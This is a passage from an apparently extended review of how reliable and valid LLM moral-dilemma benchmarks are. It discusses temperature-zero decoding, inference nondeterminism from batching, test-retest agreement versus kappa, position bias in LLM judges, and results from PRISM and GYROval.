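In the first row, temperature zero amplifies a trivial difference. In the second, it slightly sharpens a real reversal, which is what Elkins and Chun have in mind. An average rise of about 0.13 over 14 dilemmas could come from two near-ties like the first row, with the other twelve dilemmas unchanged, or from a rise of about 0.15 on each of twelve dilemmas. The direction of the change is therefore consistent with both readings, and its size isn't reliable enough to distinguish them.

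Elkins and Chun's main data, collected at temperature 0.7, provide better evidence of real framing sensitivity than their run at temperature zero. They simulated 2,000 sets of results in which framing had no effect, and all 16 models scored higher than in any of the simulations. This comparison doesn't depend on turning probabilities into fixed answers. It supports their claim that sampling noise didn't create the effect, and the run at temperature zero adds little further support.

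The main data could also show which interpretation is right. For each dilemma where a model's decision changed between framings at temperature zero, Elkins and Chun have 30 sampled answers per framing from the same model. If the model chose the same option in around 90 per cent of samples under one framing and 10 per cent under another, the reversal was real. If the share was close to 50 per cent under both, temperature zero exaggerated a near-tie.

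### Experiments that compare temperatures

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of variation across a range of temperatures. They told models to play 100 characters and rate the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 0 to 5. The questionnaire is a psychological test of which considerations matter to a person's moral judgements.

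They measure noise as the standard deviation of the ratings when the same character answers the same item repeatedly, averaged over characters and items. "Moral robustness" is 1 divided by that number. "Moral susceptibility" is the standard deviation across characters of their average ratings on each item, averaged over items. The two correspond roughly to same-prompt and cross-variant variation, except that a model playing a different character has good reason to answer differently.

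For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues obtained the probabilities of the six possible ratings and used them to calculate robustness and susceptibility at other temperatures without querying the models again. For the smallest models, the calculated values agreed well with results from 50 real repeats per question at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose. It tends to infinity as the temperature approaches zero, because the noise vanishes. Susceptibility changed more moderately with temperature.

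Measured repeatability depends heavily on temperature, and a retest at temperature zero is weak evidence of how strong a model's preference is. Differences between models were still visible at temperature 0.1. Across the 15 models in the study, the most robust, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about 33 times as robust as the least robust.

The moderate change in susceptibility is somewhat reassuring, but less so for forced choices than for ratings. If a model's average rating is 3.4 and greedy decoding always gives 3, the error is 0.4 on a five-point range. The error is nearly half the range for a forced choice where the model's probability of choosing A is 0.55 and greedy decoding always gives A. The characters also produced large differences, which rounding was less likely to distort.

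How much this matters for PRISM depends on how common near-ties are. If each variant of a near-tie falls at random on either side of an even split, only one near-tied quintet in 16 is unanimous. Near-ties would then have to make up between 33 and 45 per cent of the base conditions to produce all the split quintets Lee found.

Two other studies suggest that this is too many. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), ten configurations of five models judged 100 scenarios three times each, some at temperature zero and some at the provider's default. No configuration changed its verdict on more than seven scenarios. If a model were evenly split on a scenario, its three verdicts would include a disagreement 75 per cent of the time, so near-ties were probably rare even at the default temperature.

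In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum and the verdicts of the people who replied. They asked each model about each dilemma once for every human verdict. The models' shares of "acceptable" verdicts were closer to the human shares at temperature 1 than at temperature zero. This is expected, because a model that gives only one answer can't reproduce a 60–40 split. But even at temperature 1, the best models often gave mostly one verdict on dilemmas that divided people almost evenly, so a dilemma that is close for people isn't necessarily a near-tie for a model.

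PRISM pits two values against each other in every dilemma and uses the models' own stories, so it may contain more near-ties than either of these datasets. Near-ties probably account for some of the split quintets and real reversals for others, but the published scores aren't enough to work out the proportions.

Some studies report that temperature makes little difference. *EMNLP* (2025), a study of 14 models in the role of teachers, found that it had only modest effects on their moral profiles. In *GYROval* (2026), by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, models kept their rank order when the temperature changed. Temperature could still have large effects on single dilemmas, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. In the five-variant example, the model chooses A in 51 per cent of its answers at temperature 1 and 60 per cent at zero, although its answer to each variant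 goes from almost random to completely fixed.

Raising the temperature can distort answers too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 when models chose between two patients and had an undecided option. At 2, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost always chose that option, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B showed no significant change. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which should make the options more equally likely rather than make one dominate. Answers at a very high temperature are therefore no better a guide to a model's real preferences than answers at zero.

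### The case for temperature zero

Temperature zero makes a study easier to repeat and the effect of a deliberate change easier to see. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) gives both reasons for using greedy decoding in a study that alters a model's internal activity to improve its cultural knowledge. Random variation in the answers would make it harder to tell which changes the intervention had caused.

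Asking each version of a dilemma only once also lets a tester cover many more dilemmas on the same budget. Lee's main run took 340,200 answers with one answer per prompt, and twenty per prompt would have taken 6.8 million.

The strongest reason is that some organisations run their systems at temperature zero. If a hospital's advice system does so, a patient in the five-variant example gets A or B depending on how a staff member words the question. The model's near-indifference between the two doesn't help the patient. Miller's exception for studying a model at the new temperature covers this case. Temperature zero makes the system repeatable for identical wording, but letting the outcome depend on how the question happens to be phrased is hardly fairer than leaving it to chance.

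This argument applies only to systems that run at temperature zero. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reports that Anthropic's interface doesn't allow temperature zero when extended thinking is on, and that OpenAI's default is above zero. Many people therefore get sampled answers, which a test at temperature zero doesn't describe.

A test at temperature zero can support the claim that a given system, at a given setting, answers these versions of a dilemma differently. Lee's PCS figures are good evidence of that. They don't show that a model has a firm view that changes when the story changes, or that framing matters more than noise at other temperatures. A high TRR at temperature zero doesn't show that the model holds its values strongly either.

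Researchers can also report results at both settings. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) uses a non-zero temperature for its main questions about utilitarian ethics because a model at zero gives almost the same answer every time, which shows little about how stable that answer is under small variations. It reports the results at zero separately. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of travel preferences, repeats its main experiments at zero and finds that a small and a large model still disagree about destinations. A difference that appears at both settings is more convincing than one that appears only at zero.

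### Telling near-ties from reversals

When a model answers with a single letter, the most direct way to identify a near-tie is to read the probabilities of A and B for that first token, as Wasson and colleagues did. Miller recommends this because it removes the noise without rounding. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) similarly advise researchers who ask models to rate words to average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of keeping only the most probable one.

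The probability of the answer letter doesn't show how close the choice was if the model writes or reasons first. By the time the model reaches the letter, the earlier text has usually determined the answer, so the letter's probability is close to 100 per cent. As Bigelow and colleagues point out, the uncertainty lay in the earlier tokens. A tester who looked only at the last token would mistake a near-tie for a firm choice. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities.

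A tester can instead ask for the whole reply many times at a temperature above zero. With 20 repeats per version, a real reversal, where the probability of answering A drops from 0.95 to 0.05, would give about 19 As on one version and one on the other. Near-ties of 0.55 and 0.48 would give about 11 and 10. Showing that 0.55 and 0.48 differ would take about 400 repeats of each version, but a tester seldom needs to know this, since both are near-ties.

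Lee could do this without repeating the whole study. Twenty repeats of all five variants in 100 split quintets would take 10,000 answers per model, fewer than the 14,175 that each model gave for the values layer. Repeating a sample of unanimous quintets would also be useful, since some may consist of five weak leans in the same direction.

For PRISM, it would also matter whether the model reuses its original story or writes a new one for each repeat. If its answer varied while the story stayed the same, the dilemma was a near-tie. If its answer varied only when it wrote a new story from the same prompt, the answer depended on the story's details.

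## Why answers still change at temperature zero

When Lee gave the same models the same prompts again, between 1.4 and 8.3 per cent of the choices changed, although greedy decoding should have produced no changes. Temperature zero removes the random sampling of tokens, but the arithmetic behind the probabilities can still vary slightly between runs. Over several weeks, the model or the service that runs it can also change.

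### From rounding to a different answer

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates this with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

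The steps a model takes from prompt to probabilities normally don't depend on which part of the graphics chip (GPU) finishes first, and repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues against the common explanation that answers change because GPUs do thousands of calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

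The main cause is variation in the number of other requests on the server, which processes several users' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each processor may add up a whole row of numbers, while in a small batch several processors may share one row and combine their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. A tester can't control how busy the service is, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of the problem.

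Most of these differences have no visible effect. If the scores for tokens A and B are 5.0 and 2.0, no plausible rounding error will put B ahead. If they are 2.401 and 2.400, a change of 0.002 in either score can put B ahead, and greedy decoding then picks B. Every later token is computed from text that includes B, so the rest of the reply can diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 992 must have split many more times after that.

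The lab then replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size was the cause. The fix makes the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, so a commercial service has a reason not to use the fix.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's replies significantly. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain.

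### The same text or the same choice

The Feynman replies look very unstable when compared as whole texts. Based on the published counts, two replies picked at random would be identical at most about 7 per cent of the time, but they would give the birthplace in the same words 98 per cent of the time. The two versions of the birthplace also don't contradict each other, since Queens is part of New York City. TRR compares only the letter a model chose, so it can be high even if the model almost never writes the same text twice.

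Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models repeat their wording and their decision to refuse or comply. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or complied. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the same text all five times for 73.4 per cent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6 per cent. The decision changed much less often than the text, on 5.1 per cent of requests for Llama and 9.2 per cent for Qwen.

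Some of these changes came from the judge. On nine requests, Qwen's five replies were identical, but the judge gave them different labels. A forced choice avoids this problem because a program can read the answer letter directly.

Larsen counts a request as changed if any of its five decisions differs from the others, which is stricter than TRR's comparison of two answers. With three possible labels, a changed request has between four and eight mismatches among its ten pairs of decisions. The last column, which is not in the study, uses this range to estimate how often two decisions would match.

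| Model | Changed decisions, temperature 0 | Changed decisions, temperature 1 | Two decisions match, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 96–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 96–98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 93–96% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 90–95% |

The estimates for temperature zero are close to the TRR of 91.7 to 98.6 per cent in PRISM. They are only loosely comparable, because refusing a harmful request is a different task from choosing between two values, and a third label creates more room for disagreement. But Larsen ran fixed copies of the models, so the changes in their answers can't be due to drift, and scores like Lee's can arise without any update to a model.

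### How repeatability varies with the model and the task

Larger models tend to repeat their choices more reliably. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. They counted a question as consistent if the model gave the same answer at least nine times. The table shows the share of consistent questions on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. The lowest temperature was 0.3, so these results reflect random sampling as well as rounding.

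| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The conference version, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026), reports that consistency typically ranges from 50 to 85 per cent for small models. Larger models may be more consistent partly because they have learned more of the answers, which makes one option much more probable than the rest. Dilemmas have no correct answer to learn, so the gap between small and large models could be narrower there.

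Individual answers can change from run to run while the average stays steady. At temperature 1, Llama 3 8B answered 11 per cent of the questions consistently, but the standard deviation of its accuracy over the ten runs was 0.6 percentage points, because changes in one direction cancelled out changes in the other. The same could happen with PRISM's win-rates, so a model might rank values identically in March and April despite reversing many individual choices.

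Survey coding at temperature zero gives more repeatable results. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, had three models sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys into 22 categories, and ran every query twice. Mistral NeMo chose the same categories both times. GPT-4o had an intraclass correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Llama 3.2 had 0.94 to 0.95, depending on the prompt. This measure is designed for numerical ratings, and categories such as "fun" and "routine" have no numerical order, so 0.95 doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the codes matched.

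Mistral and Llama both ran on the researchers' own machines, but only Mistral gave the same answers every time. Downloading a model protects a study from unannounced updates but doesn't guarantee identical answers.

Repeatability can be far lower when the task is open to judgement and sampling is on. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models to judge other models' writing, giving them each prompt three times. One task was to say which of two chatbots had handled a conversation better, or whether they tied. Even the most reliable judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases.

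Turning off sampling made the verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three judges assess whether summaries were faithful to their source. The judges' accuracy was 1.4 to 3 percentage points lower without sampling than with the majority of three sampled verdicts.

### Models without a temperature setting

A tester can't always set the temperature to zero. Lee writes in the main paper that all eight models ran at temperature zero. But for the companion paper on risk signals, which uses data from March 2026, Lee ran GPT-5 Nano at low reasoning effort because the model has no temperature setting. Lee accessed the same model for the main study on 19 March, so the main paper is probably wrong about GPT-5 Nano's temperature.

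The most likely explanation is that OpenRouter, the gateway Lee used, dropped the temperature setting without returning an error, and GPT-5 Nano ran at its default of 1. Low reasoning effort limits how much the model writes before it answers, which may reduce variation, but the model still samples its output at random. The main paper doesn't state the effort level.

If GPT-5 Nano ran at temperature 1, its high test-retest reliability (TRR) would be evidence that most of its choices weren't close. Every model in the study had a TRR of at least 91.7 per cent, so GPT-5 Nano would have repeated at least that share of its choices even with sampling on. This would also fit its win-rate of 97.0 per cent for security, the highest for any value in any of the eight models.

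Users can't set the temperature of the full-size GPT-5 either, so in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) ran their main task three times to see how much the results varied. The task was to write test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96 per cent, but only 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three runs.

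Anthropic has gradually removed users' control over temperature. Its 2025 guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5 told users to set either the temperature or a related setting, top_p, but not both. OpenRouter states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports either setting and that any value a user sends will be ignored. Amazon's page for a newer model, Claude Fable 5, says the temperature "must be 1.0 or unset".

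The current model is Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave temperature unset and warns that some values return an error. The model determines when and how much to reason. Users can adjust the depth of reasoning but can't switch it off.

A tester who sends temperature zero through a gateway and gets a normal reply may report a setting the model never used, because the service may have silently ignored it. An error message would be more useful. Open models are easier to test in this respect because anyone who runs one can choose how it picks tokens.

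These restrictions also limit how long PRISM's figures will stay comparable with new results. A researcher who repeats the study with Claude Fable 5.2 can't use temperature zero, so the new TRR will include sampling noise. A TRR lower than April's would therefore not show that the newer model's values are less stable.

### What a few weeks add

A company may update its model over three to four weeks, and the name a tester uses may not show the change. Lee lists the names the study used to access its models, and only the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes a version date. A name such as "deepseek/deepseek-v3.2" could in principle point to a slightly different version a month later.

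Answers can also change when a gateway sends the March request to one host and the April request to another, since several companies may host the same open model on different hardware. The gateway OpenRouter also leaves out any setting the user doesn't specify, so the host's own default applies.

The gateway can also change how it handles requests. On 22 June 2026, OpenRouter began passing users' reasoning-effort setting to Claude 4.6 and newer models, having previously ignored it. A tester who sent the same request to the same model in early June and early July could have received answers based on different amounts of reasoning. This change came after Lee's study, so it doesn't affect those results.

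Even a little drift can noticeably lower TRR. If a model repeats 98 per cent of its choices on any one day, and an update then reverses its preference on 5 per cent of the prompts, its TRR falls to about 93 per cent. From that figure alone, a reader can't tell this model from a noisier one whose preferences never changed.

Caching usually makes answers more repeatable, because a saved answer always matches the first one. Pinhanez and colleagues ran open models themselves partly because commercial services may have undisclosed caches. Other caches store only the model's intermediate calculations for a prompt, so the model can start its reply sooner. These caches don't guarantee the same answer, and Thinking Machines Lab explains that they can introduce rounding differences by changing how the software divides up the sums.

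Leaving several weeks between the two tests, rather than several minutes, has some advantages. A cached answer is less likely to still be stored, and the server load will probably differ. Repeats sent one after another on a quiet night might all be processed in batches of similar size, and so match more often than they would in normal use.

### Retest dates that do not fit

The dates in Lee's paper rule out the stated three-week interval for two of the eight models. Lee gives 9 April 2026 as the access date for Gemma 4 31B and 10 April for Qwen 3.5 35B. Retests three weeks later would have fallen on 30 April and 1 May, but the paper had appeared by 13 April, with a TRR range that covers all eight models.

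Lee accessed the other six between 16 and 19 March and describes the results as a snapshot that ended on 10 April, 22 to 25 days later. An interval of three weeks is therefore possible for these six, but four weeks is unlikely.

The access dates could refer to the retest instead of the first run. That would solve the problem for Gemma and Qwen, but the first runs of the models dated 16 March would then fall in February, before the study period Lee gives. Alternatively, Lee may have retested Gemma and Qwen after a few days or less, or used data from an earlier, unreported run. Lee doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the paper appears to exist only in its April version.

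Gemma and Qwen were retested after a shorter interval than the other six models. Retesting after a short interval measures noise better than retesting after a long one, so this matters less for Lee's main argument than one might expect. But the two models' scores may not be comparable with those of the other six, which had more time to drift. If Gemma or Qwen had the highest test-retest reliability (TRR), 98.6 per cent, the short interval might be part of the reason.

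### Reading a TRR of 92 to 99 per cent

At temperature zero, a TRR in this range means that a service returned the same letter on two occasions for 92 to 99 of every 100 prompts. This is a useful baseline for judging how much the answers change when the wording changes. If drift caused some of the differences, agreement within a single day would have been higher, and if the service returned saved answers, the true agreement could be lower.

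The score says little about how strong a model's preferences are, because at this setting even a slight lean usually produces a fixed answer.

Rounding in the final step is unlikely to explain all the changed answers. If rounding can move the probability of A by at most one percentage point, only dilemmas where that probability is between 49 and 51 per cent could change, and two answers to such a dilemma would differ at most half the time. A flip rate of 8.3 per cent would then require about 17 per cent of all dilemmas to fall within that range. In the least repeatable model, the changes more probably began in the text it wrote before choosing, or came from drift or a temperature that wasn't really zero.

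Part of the agreement is also due to chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that if two raters favour the same label, and each independently gives it to 95 per cent of items, they will agree about 90 per cent of the time. Lee's balanced assignment of A and B avoids this extreme, but random letters would still match about half the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, the TRRs range from 83 to 97.

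A model can also have a high overall TRR and still change its answer often on close decisions. Some dilemmas are so one-sided that a model almost never changes its answer, and these raise the average. Between 31 and 43 per cent of PRISM's quintets were split. If all the changed answers were in those quintets, a model with an overall flip rate of 8.3 per cent would change its answer on 19 to 27 per cent of their dilemmas when asked again.

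## What a stable answer does not show

Suppose a model answers the hospital question by choosing the option with more words. If the tester always describes isolation in more words than letting the patient leave, the model will choose isolation in all five variants and again a month later. Its PCS and TRR will both be 100 per cent, although its choices have nothing to do with security or self-direction. The two scores measure whether an answer repeats, which does not establish its validity, meaning that it measures what the tester says it does, in this case the weight the model gives to the two values.

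Stability matters for validity because random answers can't reflect a model's values. A high stability score means the answers are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be due to anything that stays the same between tests, including something unrelated to the model's values.

### Repeatable verdicts, biased judges

Validity is easier to check where an independent standard exists. Many companies and researchers use language models as judges to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The verdict shouldn't depend on which reply comes first, and in some tests one reply is objectively correct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature zero and collected about 541,000 verdicts.

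They measured repeatability and position bias in 16 of the judges. For repeatability, they ran the same comparisons three to five times with response caching turned off. For position bias, they showed each judge every pair of replies in both orders and calculated how far the first reply's share of wins was from one half.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Correct on JudgeBench |
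|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 96.4% |

JudgeBench is a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, and guessing would get about half of them right. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the three judges, so a tester who considered only repeatability would have picked it, even though it was the worst. It was the most biased and did only moderately better than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable and far more accurate.

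The size of the bias is less certain than it looks in the table. If every verdict names a winner, a bias of 0.192 means that position decided at least 38 per cent of Qwen's verdicts. But if judges can also declare a tie, and a tie counts as a comparison the first reply didn't win, a judge with no position bias could get the same score by declaring ties 38 per cent of the time. The results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that something like this happened. Without ties, its bias of 0.057 would require it to change its verdict on at least 11 per cent of pairs when the order changed, but it did so on only 7.7 per cent.

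A judge that always picked the first reply would have a perfect test-retest score but be useless. Test-retest reliability (TRR) in PRISM has the same limitation, since a model can score highly without judging well.

### Firmer verdicts after training

A tester can detect position bias by swapping the options, but a model that passes this test may still fail others. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping that a model that argued better would also judge better.

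The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma, following an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. They then tested the model on three sets of questions it hadn't trained on.

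| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that reversed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Fables matched to the correct moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options now affected the model's answers less than half as often, but the model had become slightly more likely to accept a user's one-sided account and slightly worse at the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one, and that the premises in the prompt are the easiest to use.

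Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt had even more mixed effects. Only 2.1 per cent of verdicts then reversed with the order of the options, and the model sided with the storyteller in 26.8 per cent of conflicts, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of posts. Training made the model more consistent on only one kind of task. When the trained model compared two arguments written by people, swapping their order changed its preference in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

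The losses from training are small. The rise in accepted framings amounts to about 32 of 1,391 posts, although a larger model's scores for the same replies put the rise higher, at 4.3 percentage points. The researchers trained one small model, once per version. Accepting a user's framing is sometimes reasonable, and matching a fable to its moral partly tests reading. Some of the improvement in consistency may also reflect less noise, because the model sampled its answers at temperature 0.7 and a more decisive model would reverse less often by chance. The safest conclusion is that halving the reversals brought no clear gain on the other tests.

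Consistency may still be a weak sign of competence. Caspar Oesterheld had 32 models rate critiques on conceptual topics such as philosophy, along with slightly reworded versions of them. Models that ranked the critiques more accurately also tended to be more consistent between wordings, with a correlation of 0.38 excluding one extremely inconsistent model and 0.19 including it. But GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

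A model can look consistent simply by giving nearly every critique the same rating. Oesterheld corrected for this by dividing a model's inconsistency by the overall variance of its ratings, so a model gets no credit for ratings that hardly vary.

### Agreement and reliability

The same problem led psychologists to distinguish agreement from reliability. Agreement is how often an answer repeats. Reliability, in the technical sense, is how well a measurement distinguishes the people or things it measures:

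reliability = variance between respondents / (variance between respondents + error variance)

Suppose a test estimates models' win-rates for security with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the models' true win-rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96. If the models are nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. The test is equally precise in both cases, but in the second, most of the variation in scores is error, so a ranking of the models would mostly reflect chance.

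For answers that fall into categories, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated sets of answers would match if each had the same proportions as the real answers. The table shows four imaginary models that each answer 200 prompts twice. Each changes its choice on ten prompts, five in each direction.

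| Security both times | Self-direction both times | Changed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 10 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 180 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 0.64 |
| 188 | 2 | 10 | 95% | 0.26 |
| 190 | 0 | 10 | 95% | −0.03 |

The model in the last row chooses security 97.5 per cent of the time on each date, so its answers on the two dates would match 95.1 per cent of the time by chance. Its kappa is slightly below zero because repeating the test does not reveal which prompts might lead it to choose self-direction.

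This doesn't mean that the model is unstable. Agreement is the right measure for a hospital that wants the same advice for the same prompt, and 95 per cent may be good enough. A researcher who wants to know which dilemmas make the model favour self-direction should look at kappa instead, and would learn nothing from the few times this model chose it.

Test-retest reliability (TRR) measures how often a model's repeated answers agree. In PRISM's defence dilemmas, six of the eight models chose security more than 95 per cent of the time when it was an option. At those rates, these models' repeated answers would match more than 90 per cent of the time even if they were independent of each other, so high retest agreement on those dilemmas is almost inevitable.

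Kappa also depends on whether the tester codes the answers by letter or by value. Lee assigns the values evenly to A and B, so the model in the last row would give about as many As as Bs, and its kappa for letters would be about 0.90. The model has to respond to the text of the prompt to find the option that stands for security, but coding its answers by value shows that it hardly distinguishes one dilemma from another.

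Norman and colleagues also compare raw agreement with kappa. On MT-Bench, where people have judged pairs of chatbot replies, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than the model judges' raw agreement with people. Chance agreement of about one third, which they give as the reason, explains only part of this gap. At that rate, 85 per cent raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest.

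### Steady answers and shifting averages in GYROval

A model can repeat each answer almost perfectly while its average score depends heavily on which questions the tester asks. GYROval, a September 2026 benchmark of cultural values by Didenko and colleagues, provides a large example. It uses two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality.

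The benchmark has 224 distinct items, one for every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight narrower values. Each item is a short story with two defensible options. A model's score is the share of its answers that favour the secular or emancipative option.

Didenko and colleagues gave the items to 20 models at temperature zero, with 30 runs per item for 17 models and 50 for the other three. Self-consistency ranged from 91.7 per cent for Sonar Pro to 100 per cent for six models, with a median of about 99.5 per cent. Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave the same answers as each other throughout, so in effect the study covers 19 models.

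The average score was much less steady across roles.

| The model's role | Secular or emancipative answers |
|---|---|
| Judging someone else's behaviour | 79.7% |
| Advising | 66.9% |
| Choosing on someone's behalf | 61.9% |
| Acting as an agent | 57.3% |

A tester who only asked models to judge other people would find them far more secular and emancipative than one who only asked them to act, even though each tester would get nearly the same answers on repeating their own questions.

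Some of the 22-point difference between roles may come from the stories, because each role has its own. Results varied about as much by theme, which also comes with different stories, from 54.9 per cent for science to 75.6 per cent for family. Changes that kept the same stories had much less effect. Translating the stories into Russian moved the averages by about 3 points, and turning on reasoning in five models left 90 to 97 per cent of choices unchanged.

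Chance differences between items matter even more for single models, because each role has only 28 items per scale. Even if the role made no difference, the highest and lowest of a model's four averages would typically differ by about 18 points by chance. The published gaps range from 7 points for DeepSeek V3.2 on the emancipative scale to 50 for the Russian model A-vibe on the sacred–secular scale. A gap of 50 points almost certainly reflects more than chance, but one of 20 points is weak evidence that the role matters. Putting the same stories in all four roles would settle whether it does.

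### How well the ranking held up

Didenko and colleagues argue that the order of the models is more stable than their scores. They measure the stability of the order with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when several rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. Across the four roles, *W* was 0.74 on the emancipative scale and 0.51 on the sacred–secular scale. On average, the rankings from two roles therefore had a correlation of 0.65 on the first scale and 0.35 on the second.

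Even perfectly stable models wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the roles use different items. Didenko and colleagues estimate ceilings of about 0.80 and 0.56 by exchanging items between roles. The top of the ranking changed little, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first or second in every role on both scales. Some models in the middle moved a long way, such as T-lite, which went from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale. The ranking is therefore useful for identifying the extremes, but an average correlation of 0.35 is weak evidence that models keep their order when the role changes.

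Temperature had the smallest effect on the ranking. When eleven models answered the items again at their makers' recommended temperatures, *W* for the two combined rankings was 0.96, compared with an average of 0.5 for unrelated rankings. No model's average changed significantly on either scale. A large bias of the kind Miller describes would probably have shown up here, but a small one could have gone unnoticed, because detecting a 3-point difference typically takes about 1,000 items, according to Didenko and colleagues.

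A more serious problem is that the options always appeared in the same order. A word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. The second option was also slightly longer on average. A model that favoured second or longer options would therefore look secular and emancipative in every run, at either temperature and in both languages. An early pilot found no substantial order effect, but no record of its sample size or results survives. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat part of the study with the options swapped.

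The researchers also looked for evidence of validity inside several open models. They found patterns of internal activity that predicted which option a model would choose, and adding these patterns reversed between 50 and 100 per cent of its choices. But a pattern that represents "the second option" would produce the same results, because the second option is so often the secular or emancipative one. The researchers didn't run this analysis on the 40 control items they had set aside, so they can't show that the patterns are specific to values.

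### Stated values and choices

A score that measures a model's values should help predict what the model does in other situations. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models and 47 people. Both groups answered a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. They then read real requests for advice from Reddit and chose among four actions, each written to express a different value.

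Rewording the instructions changed the models' scores by about 9 per cent on the questionnaire and 2.5 per cent on the advice questions. Yet the values the models endorsed in the questionnaire predicted their choices poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people.

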